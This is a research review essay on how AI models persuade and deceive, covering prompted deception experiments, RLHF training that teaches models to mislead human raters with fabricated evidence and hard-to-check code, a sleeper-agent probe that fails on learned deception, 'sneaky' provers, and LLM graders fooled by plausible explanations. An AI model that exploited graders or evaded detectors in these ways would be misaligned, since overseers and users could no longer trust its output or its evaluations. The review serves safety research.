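The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight paid hours. The fundraisers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

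In a final experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

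The paper describes no condition in which a persuader had to argue for a false claim. The models argued for policies or for a donation and were told to use facts. The main results also average across several models, so they show that AI persuades better than people but not whether stronger models persuade better than weaker ones.

The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A capable model that invented evidence would therefore probably lose little credibility with its audience.

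### From opinions to facts

A model needs some of the same skills to persuade someone about a minimum wage as to persuade them that Munch painted *The Ballet of the Swan*. In both cases, it has to produce relevant material quickly and respond to what the person says. Getting better at these skills should also help it argue for false claims.

The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because prior knowledge gives people some protection on questions of fact, as it did in the quiz. A model arguing for a falsehood also has fewer true facts to choose from than one arguing for a policy, which may be part of why the truth constraint weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories.

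Model rankings may not fully carry over from political persuasion to conspiracy theories either. Claude was the most persuasive model in both Chen and colleagues' political conversations and Costello and colleagues' conspiracy conversations. But Gemini 3 beat Grok 4 on politics, and Grok 4 beat Gemini 3 Pro at promoting conspiracy theories.

### Ability and willingness

A model's average effect depends on how often it argues as instructed:

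average effect = (share of conversations where it complies × its effect there) + (share where it doesn't × its effect there)

Suppose a strong model raises belief by 25 points when it complies, but complies in only 20% of conversations and lowers belief by 12 points in the rest. Its average effect is 5 − 9.6, or about −5 points. A weaker model that always complies and raises belief by 10 points would look like the better deceiver, although it is less able. Costello and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 likewise reflect how often it complied as well as how well it can deceive, because it mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote.

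Counting only the conversations in which a model complied can still bias the comparison, because a model may comply more readily when a theory is plausible, and plausible theories are easier to promote. A better approach is to test a version of the model without safeguards, as Costello and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

Stronger models are not consistently more or less willing to attempt harmful persuasion. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, which earlier models had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including those to promote mass murder, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in 35% of cases on the same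 harmful topics. These figures measure how often models tried to persuade, not whether they succeeded. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model's tendency to manipulate also varies with the task, so a refusal rate measured on one kind of request may not apply to another.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities for which its safety framework sets warning levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. They told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals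 to fear or guilt, in some conversations and not to deceive in the others.

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers asked it to and in 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, with no detectable difference between them. On health, the version asked to manipulate was better at reversing people's preferences. How often a model manipulates is therefore a poor predictor of how well the manipulation works.

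Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, so their results don't show whether stronger models manipulate better. The results do provide a baseline for testing later models. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a trend found in one country may not hold in another.

The risk of misuse depends on the most persuasive model that will comply, which may be a small open model that someone has trained to persuade.

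### Better honest models against better deceptive ones

If models become more persuasive in general, honest ones do too. The quiz by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the benefit of honest advice and the harm of deceptive advice might balance, with Claude as the stronger persuader and paid humans as the weaker. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when honest and lowered it by 15.1 when deceptive, while the humans raised or lowered it by 7.8. The table shows the average change in accuracy for different mixtures of honest and deceptive advice, assuming that the mixture doesn't affect how much people trust the advice.

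| Share of advice that is honest | Claude | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −8.3 points | −3.9 points |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 75% | +5.4 | +3.9 |
| 90% | +9.5 | +6.2 |

The stronger persuader makes people better off when most advice is honest and worse off when most of it is deceptive. When half of it is deceptive, people do slightly worse, but the loss is within the margin of error. The benefits of stronger models therefore don't automatically offset their risks, and the result depends on how people use them.

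A stronger honest model could also protect people by rebutting a deceptive one, as Khan and colleagues' debates and GPT-4o's corrections of its own false claims suggest. But in both cases, the honest side was about as capable as the deceptive side and had a chance to reply.

Researchers could test whether stronger honest models offset stronger deceptive ones by pairing a weak or strong deceptive model with a weak or strong honest one and showing each pairing to different people. If people are at least as accurate with two strong models as with two weak ones, honest argument has improved enough to offset better deception. The mixed pairs would show how much accuracy falls when the deceiver has the stronger model. Another group should see only the deceptive side, because someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer and no rebuttal.

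## Models told to deceive and models that learned to mislead from human approval

Nearly all the false arguments described so far came from models that researchers had told to argue for something false. AI safety researchers also worry about models that learn to mislead without being told to. Training on human approval can reward answers that only sound right, so a chatbot may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Researchers often study prompted deception as a substitute for this case, partly because writing a prompt takes far fewer resources than training a model.

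### Where the incentive comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate or compare a model's answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the first model over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that RLHF's effect is easiest to understand as a change in style.

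The incentive to mislead enters because the training never uses correctness itself. It uses a prediction of what people approve, and approval depends on two things:

approval = share of answers that are right × acceptance of right answers + share that are wrong × acceptance of wrong answers

Suppose a model is right half the time, and a judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The judge then approves 65% of its answers. If the model raises its accuracy to 60%, approval rises by 3 points. If it instead makes its wrong answers convincing enough that the judge accepts 60% of them, approval rises by 5 points. If a judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, greater accuracy doesn't raise approval.

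Training can also turn a rare habit into a common one. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With the usual penalty, fully optimised training changes how often the model gives each kind of answer as follows:

share after training ∝ share before training × e^(reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the reward is how often judges accept the answer. Suppose a model backs 1% of its wrong answers with an invented quotation, and judges accept 60% of those and 30% of the rest. If β is 0.05, the odds of an invented quotation rise by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, so about 80% of wrong answers now contain one. Judges then accept 54% of wrong answers, up from 30%.

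*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which human preferences skew the reward so that the model drifts towards agreeing with its users. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a related problem with automatic graders, where even a modest rate of false acceptance matters because training can repeatedly reinforce the same exploitable error.

### The main measurement

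In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on two tasks. People then judged output from before and after the training, without being told which was which.

The first task used two-option questions about long passages from QuALITY, the reading dataset in the debate experiments. The model chose an answer and argued for it. Then 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, or perhaps 3,700 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of it in three minutes.

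In the second task, the model wrote short Python programs, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups had passed a trial round in which Wen and colleagues dropped careless people and those who agreed blindly with the model. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on human verdicts on arguments from the debate study by Khan and colleagues, and the other on the preferences of people comparing chatbots on the public site Chatbot Arena. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that people write about 2.4 simple tests per program, so this reward approximated how people check code.

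| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three runs while correctness barely changed. In the first run, people judging the trained model were wrong more than half the time. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a difference in questions doesn't explain why the trained model's wrong answers were more convincing.

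People became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient towards all answers. By a rough calculation from the published figures, their acceptance of right answers moved by no more than about ten points in any run, and not in a consistent direction.

The judges tried at least as hard with the trained model's output as with the original model's. They used the full three minutes on reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of them made more errors on the trained model's output. The result was strongest for reading (p = 0.003 in both runs) and borderline for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten judges.

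Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly. It might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other, or cite evidence unrelated to its answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. On a question about redirecting money towards open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The judge agreed with the model and cited the statistics as a reason.

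The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled code, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. One faulty program passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of those hidden tests but often failed a judge's first test.

### Why the models did not get more accurate

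Wen and colleagues attribute the result to flaws in the reward. When they rewarded only correct output in a further run, correctness rose, and false acceptance increased much less than under the imperfect rewards.

A later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, gives a more specific explanation and shows that the result is less general. They inspected the code and found that during training the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 89% of cases the shortened passage did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the passage.

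So the reading model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it anyway. Greater accuracy counted for almost nothing in the approval formula, so the model could improve its score only by sounding more convincing. Chandna and colleagues reproduced the finding that reward rose while accuracy did not. They also found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

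They then gave both models the full passage, which required a newer base model (Llama 3.1), and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to about 70%, from either 36% or 49% (they report both figures). When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. By their definition, the model had stopped exploiting the reward. But a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat may still be learning to sound right, which is roughly what happened in the original experiment.

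Chandna and colleagues repeated only the run with chatbot preferences, not the human study. They therefore showed that a better-informed model learns to be right more often, but not how convincing it is on the 30% of questions it still gets wrong. A model can become more accurate overall and also more convincing when it is wrong.

The programming result holds up best against the criticism, but it also has the least human evidence behind it. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

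The original team replied in the same write-up that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that a reward model without the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long document. They also argued that they never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and that whether a set-up counts as intentional is a matter of degree. The first point is partly convincing, because their own judges couldn't read the whole passage either. But those judges could look things up, and the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, which the team cited as a precedent, had software that verified quotations.

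The dispute affects how far the finding generalises. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites the experiment as a "powerful, real-world demonstration" that flawed rewards can push a model into persuasive sophistry. Given the reanalysis, I would treat it as showing what happens when neither the model nor the source of its reward can find the right answer. Chandna and colleagues accept the broader theory and say that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. They doubt that this experiment shows how often misleading behaviour emerges when developers train on paid raters' judgments.

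### A detector built on intended deception

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a method for catching deliberately planted misbehaviour would catch their models. Anthropic researchers designed the method for "sleeper agents", models trained to write insecure code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The method compares a model's internal activity when answering "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it is a helpful AI, and uses the difference to score later output.

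This probe scored 99.3% AUROC on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. On the model trained for human approval, the probe did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues made it more flexible and tuned its settings.

A likely reason is that the sleeper agent behaves differently when the trigger appears, which a probe can detect. A model that has learned to write convincing arguments may produce its right and wrong answers in the same way. In the reading task, it often hadn't seen enough of the passage for the two to differ. The failure of one kind of probe on small models is a good reason not to assume that a detector tested on instructed deception will work on the learned kind, though it doesn't rule out that some other method could detect misleading output.

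### A model rewarded for deceiving a checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied a case between instructing a model to deceive and ordinary training on human approval. They wanted solutions to school maths problems that people could easily check, so they trained a large model, the prover, against a smaller one, the verifier, which estimated whether a solution was correct.

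The prover had two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, the researchers prompted it to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer, and it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions that included the latest tricks, then trained the prover against it.

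Early sneaky solutions could be absurd. One answered a question about leftover lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one, working out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon, set out every step neatly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. That rounds up to four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate's share came to $100 instead of $75.

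The evidence that the sneaky solutions fooled people is weak. The main human study gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution, but it tested only the helpful solutions and those from a model trained purely for correctness. Only an earlier pilot, with ten people and a one-minute limit, tested the sneaky solutions. The pilot's judges caught the flaws less often in later rounds, although they still did fairly well. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected the trend, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this caution.

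Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version closer to approval training, with no roles and a reward only for convincing the verifier. The prover learned to exploit the small verifiers, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Yet people judged its solutions about as accurately in later rounds as in earlier ones. This evidence is also weak because it comes from the same pilot, but it shows that a model that learns to fool an automatic judge doesn't necessarily fool people. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model did learn to fool people too, perhaps because its reward imitated how people check code.

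In the main study, training purely for correctness also made solutions harder to judge. The solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Evaluators can therefore miss errors even when nobody has trained the model to be persuasive.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), has one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check. It gives the sneaky writer the correct answer, so the writer can avoid that answer without solving the problem. A model told to deceive usually needs this kind of help. In the persuasion experiments, too, researchers decided which answer was wrong before the model began to argue. A model trained on approval, however, can defend a wrong answer without knowing the right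 one.

### How the cases compare

| | Prompted deception | Prompted and rewarded deception | Learned misleading output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The quiz by Liu and colleagues | The sneaky prover | The models trained by Wen and colleagues |
| Who intends the falsehood | The person who writes the prompt | The researchers, through prompt and reward | Nobody, although flaws in the reward encourage it |
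| Fit to the judge | General persuasive skill, plus replies to what the judge writes | Repeated training against a small verifier | Repeated training against an imitation of human approval |
| How errors stay hidden | Invented sources, selected facts, confident wording | One wrong step in tidy working | Consistent arguments, relevant-looking evidence, code that passes simple tests |
| Detection | The instruction is visible to anyone who has the prompt | The same, and retrained verifiers become harder to fool | No instruction to find, and one probe failed |

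The two effects can't be ranked by size. In the quiz, people chose the wrong answer about 16 points more often when Claude argued for it than when they worked alone. Approval training raised false acceptance by 18 to 24 points, but that figure compares two models that both argued for the wrong answer, on other tasks and with other judges. A proper comparison would give people the same questions and the same wrong answers. One group would see a model defend those answers on instruction, and the other would see the same model defend them after approval training.

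### When prompted deception overstates the danger

Most of these experiments use equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This exaggerates how often people encounter a persuasive defence of a wrong answer, because a model trained on approval defends a wrong answer only when it makes a mistake. If persuasive defences raise the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts by 20 percentage points, the judge's accuracy falls by 10 points when half the answers are wrong, but by only one point when 5% are.

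Experimenters also ask the model for the strongest case it can make, and sometimes let it invent sources. An ordinary mistake, by contrast, may come with a hedge or a visible gap in the reasoning. Approval training removes such clues only if judges fail to penalise the result, and the reanalysis by Chandna and colleagues suggests that a model with enough information can earn more reward by being right. On tasks where raters can check the answer quickly, a model told to deceive is probably a poor guide to what approval training would produce.

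### When it understates the danger

On tasks that raters can't check, training on human approval can make a model more misleading than telling it to deceive. A prompt draws on the persuasive skill a model already has. In training, the model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones people accept, so the model can find weaknesses specific to those judges, such as their reliance on two or three simple tests. The models prompted to deceive in the quiz and headline experiments had no such feedback.

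Prompted deception can also leave traces that training removes. In the 2023 consultancies, GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges were right more often when it was dishonest than when it was honest. Kirchner and colleagues measured something similar by training a very small model to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones. By the end of the first round, it could use surface features to tell them apart almost perfectly, but its accuracy stayed close to chance throughout the last round.

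Safeguards widen the gap further. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side when researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory, so it would appear fairly safe in a study of prompted deception. That result depends on the model recognising a harmful instruction. Training on human approval involves no such instruction, so a model that reliably refuses to lie on request could still give wrong answers that people find convincing.

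Kenton and colleagues' AI judges caught fewer of a consultant's own mistakes than of the wrong answers researchers had assigned, probably because models make mistakes mostly on questions that are also hard for judges. The missing passages in Wen and colleagues' experiment created that situation artificially. It would arise without any bug if developers asked a model for work that it couldn't yet do well and that its raters didn't have time to check.

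## When the judge is a language model

Models produce answers far faster than people can check them, so developers increasingly use other models as graders, both to score new systems and to supply rewards in training. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, note that human evaluation is slow, costly and hard to scale. Model graders would fix the problem of persuasive wrong answers only if they were misled less often than people are. Some models resist well on some tasks, but many accept more wrong answers when the answers come with explanations.

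### Ordinary and persuasive explanations

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can process images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-level scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the 180 answers in the main set, of which 84 were right and 96 were ordinary mistakes.

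The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. In some cases the judge saw no explanation. In the plain condition, it saw 80 to 100 words by GPT-5.4 mini on why this was the answer. In the step-by-step condition, it saw the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering. In the persuasive condition, it saw a version of that reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had rewritten to win the reader over, using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, expert endorsement or threats. The researchers also used two control texts to check whether any text at all would have the same effect.

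| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Control: vague text that fits any question | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Control: reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A good judge would have a high figure in the first column and a low one in the second. Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with a plain explanation, 13.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion. On average, then, deliberate persuasion lowered rejection no more than an ordinary plausible argument did. Across the 41 techniques, how rhetorical the texts were also did not correlate with how far rejection fell.

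This result applies to persuasive wording, not to invented evidence. GPT-5.4 mini had instructions to keep the original evidence and not make up visual details, whereas Claude in the quiz could invent a monastery registry. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) gave models fabricated evidence for false claims, and in the hardest setting they lost between 43.8% and 82.5% of their original accuracy. Wording alone may still matter on other tasks, since *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that adding persuasive phrases to maths solutions raised the scores that model graders gave them.

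The vague text made the judges slightly stricter, so an empty reason didn't persuade these models as it supposedly persuaded people at the copying machine. To persuade the models, an explanation had to support the particular answer.

None of the experiments on people described so far compares a plain explanation with a persuasive one for the same wrong answer. The detective-story debates come closest, but their original cases were already written to win an argument. Cai and colleagues' human raters checked only whether the explanations were readable and coherent, not whether they were convincing. The experiment would be simple to run on people with the same texts.

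### A lower threshold, not worse discernment

Explanations also lowered the rate at which judges rejected right answers by about 11 points. Cai and colleagues used the formulas given earlier to separate changes in discernment from changes in the acceptance threshold. The threshold fell by 0.39 to 0.45, so judges became clearly more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. Discernment hardly changed on average (+0.04 to +0.09), although the intervals include gains and losses of up to about 0.2 or 0.3.

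Judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5% and does not reflect most of the damage.

The judges performed poorly even without explanations. Their average rejection rates imply a discernment of only about 0.5, and they accepted more than half the wrong answers. One reason may be that the researchers set the judges' reasoning to the lowest level available. They had kept only questions that GPT-5.4 could answer with extended thinking, but with reasoning switched off, it answered 58.9% of the main set correctly. Judges allowed to think for longer might resist explanations better, although asking six of the open models to reason in writing before their verdict reduced the effect of explanations only slightly.

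Explanations also reversed some confident verdicts. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36% to 39% were accepted once they came with a plausible explanation. With the vague control text, 10% were accepted, which gives an idea of how often verdicts change for other reasons.

Judges can be misled even when they know the answer. For each question in a further set of 70 easy ones, GPT-5.4 mini deliberately wrote a wrong answer and a persuasive explanation for it. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw the persuasive one.

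### Weaker and stronger judges

The average drop of about 13 points in the main set combines a large drop for open models, whose weights anyone can download, with a small one for closed models. The eight open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points when they were shown an explanation. For the six closed models, the published figures imply an average drop of only 1.5 to 4.6 points. The open models were fairly small, so size may matter more than openness. Before seeing explanations, they also rejected far more right answers than the closed models did (32.3% against 11.3%), which left them more room to become lenient.

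Two closed models rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Gemini became slightly stricter with any text, even the vague text, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on it. Luna's discernment improved, but it did so with the vague text too. These gains are at most about ten answers out of 96. On a separate set of questions about everyday scenes, plain explanations lowered Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75% to 71%.

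Tu and colleagues found a similar divide in text-only tasks, where judges saw an answer either alone or with the reasoning behind it. The table shows results for three of their judges on factual questions, of which the answering model, Qwen3-8B, answered only 23% correctly. The rates and d′ are calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ |
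|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to catch errors. On these questions, however, the two strong judges mainly became stricter, which raised their agreement with the correct verdict because most of the answers were wrong. The raw reasoning also contained visible doubts ("Maybe the answer is 1958"), which a polished explanation would leave out. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers.

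The link between capability and resistance goes back to an experiment on models that are now several generations old. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) collected more than 10,000 misleading explanations for exam questions from GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama-2. They told the models that a wrong answer had "already been proven to be correct", or a right one incorrect, and asked for an explanation, without asking them to lie. The same four models then judged the answers with and without these explanations.

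GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. More capable judges gave up fewer correct verdicts (the correlation was about −0.6), but Heitkoetter and colleagues call their advantage slight. Before reading any explanation, the weakest judge, Llama-2 7B, accepted 77% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The bare statement "this answer is correct" misled it more than any model's explanation did, but affected GPT-3.5 much less.

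The judging prompt may have made all four models more compliant, because it included the statement that "the explanation justifies the answer". Greater capability doesn't always make a model harder to mislead, either. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which larger models deferred more to false legal information that looked authoritative.

### People and models judging the same material

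In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans and three language models to rate the logic of the same news comments from 1 to 5, to compare how well people and models judge arguments. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. The researchers also varied what they told participants about who had written the comments.

These labels swayed people much more than they swayed the models. People rated fallacious comments about 3.4 when the comments were labelled as written by a human, with or without AI help, and between 2.4 and 2.6 when they were labelled as written mainly by an AI or had no label. The models barely changed their ratings with the label, and overall they rated fallacious comments lower than people did.

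That doesn't make the models better judges, because two of them also rated sound comments more harshly. The gap between the average ratings of sound and fallacious comments was about 1.4 points for people who saw no label, 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.7 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People who saw no label therefore told the comments apart at least as well as the models did, but the gap was only about 0.5 for people who saw a misleading label. These comparisons are approximate, because a gap in average ratings is only a rough measure of discernment.

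Other comparisons suggest that people and models respond to different things. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used online arguments where the person who started the discussion had said whether a reply changed their view. Models' judgments of the same replies agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance (κ of 0.08 to 0.18). New information and assertive language swayed people more, while models favoured neatly formatted replies that stayed close to the topic. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate helped people but not the weaker AI judges. Findings about model judges, including the finding that persuasive wording adds nothing, may therefore not hold for people.

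These comparisons can't settle who should do the grading. Both studies used opinions and arguments rather than cases for a wrong factual answer. The human results also depend on who takes part and how long they have, and paid participants reading short comments may tell us little about specialists checking code. Average scores also don't show whether graders make the same mistakes. If a developer uses one model to grade everything, a style of argument that fools it once may fool it every time, whereas a group of people will probably make more varied mistakes.

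### Telling the judge to be sceptical

Cai and colleagues added one sentence to the prompts of ten of their judge models, which then rated answers accompanied by persuasive explanations. The last column is calculated from the average rates.

| Instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 |
| Explanation, no added sentence | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 |
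| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 |

The two warnings did almost nothing. The instruction to be conservative recovered 6 of the 16 points lost because of the explanations, mostly by making judges stricter in general. About three-quarters of that gain came from two small Gemma models, and one of them, Gemma 3-12B, went from rejecting 10% of right answers to 25%. The same trade-off makes it hard to assess warnings given to people.

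Telling judges to solve the problem first also did little, but this was a weak test. The explanation was already in the prompt, and the judges could output only the letter of their verdict, so they had nowhere to write down their own answer. A better test would ask judges for their answer before showing them the explanation.

Other 2026 work on cautious judges has found similar drawbacks. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, judges used an incomplete record to check whether documents were up to date. When warned about the gaps, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of the errors they had missed, but their false alarms returned too. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) calls the rejection of short but valid reasoning a "paranoia tax".

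More specific instructions may not be enough either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could spot AI agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. Telling GPT-4o, one of the judges, that an agent can't change anything by only reading data raised its AUROC from 0.39 to 0.54, about the same as guessing (0.5).

### Giving the judge evidence

Explanations seem to do less harm when the judge can check them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review an assistant's recommendations, such as an affordable French restaurant in Nashville. Each wrong recommendation broke one requirement, and the judges could always see a customer review that exposed the problem. They rejected at least 99% of wrong recommendations on average, even when the assistant falsely claimed to have double-checked the broken requirement.

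The detailed explanations instead made judges too suspicious. The judges rejected 39% of correct recommendations when given no explanation and 60% when given the most detailed ones. The three open models accounted for most of the increase, while two versions of Claude Opus changed little. Many of the false rejections happened because the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and labelling the reviews considerably reduced these errors. The researchers had warned every judge that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told the judge to verify claims. Because no group went without these instructions, it is unclear how much they contributed to the accuracy or the suspicion.

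Giving a judge evidence can help it tell errors from correct claims, whereas telling it to be sceptical mostly changes how readily it flags anything. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave a judge the source document that an answer should have relied on. The share of errors it caught rose from 61% to 92%, and false flags per error-free answer fell from 12.4 to 7.5. When given a document from an unrelated question, the judge caught 76% of errors, but only because it flagged more of everything, and its false flags rose to 20.9 per error-free answer.

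## What persuasive wrong answers do to grading

Developers use graders, human or automatic, to compare models and to supply rewards in training. They usually judge a grader by its average grading accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on whatever answers it happened to receive:

average grading accuracy = share of answers that are right × acceptance of right answers + share that are wrong × rejection of wrong answers

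Worst-case grading accuracy is a grader's accuracy when each wrong answer is argued for as persuasively as possible within set limits, such as a maximum length. Suppose 70% of answers are right, and a grader accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of ordinary wrong answers and 60% of the most persuasive wrong answers. The right answers it accepts make up 63% of all answers. The wrong answers it rejects add 21% when they are ordinary, for an average accuracy of 84%, and 12% when they are as persuasive as possible, for a worst-case accuracy of 75%.

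A grader that is more accurate on average can be less accurate when wrong answers are written to persuade. Another grader might also accept 90% of right answers, but 35% of ordinary wrong ones and 40% of persuasive ones. Its average accuracy is lower (82.5%), but its worst-case accuracy is higher (81%). A developer who compared only averages would pick the grader that is easier to fool.

A grader's average accuracy is a poor guide to its worst case when the model is rewarded for getting its answers accepted. The average depends on which wrong answers existed when it was measured, and training favours new ones that the grader is more likely to accept. As noted earlier, when most answers are right, the average also barely changes even if the grader accepts more of the wrong ones.

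### How the worse model can rank first

Suppose a developer ranks two models by how often the first grader accepts their answers. The plain model is right 70% of the time and makes ordinary mistakes. The persuasive model is right 60% of the time and defends its mistakes well.

| Model | From right answers | From wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% × 90% = 63% | 30% × 30% = 9% | 72% |
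| Persuasive | 60% × 90% = 54% | 40% × 60% = 24% | 78% |

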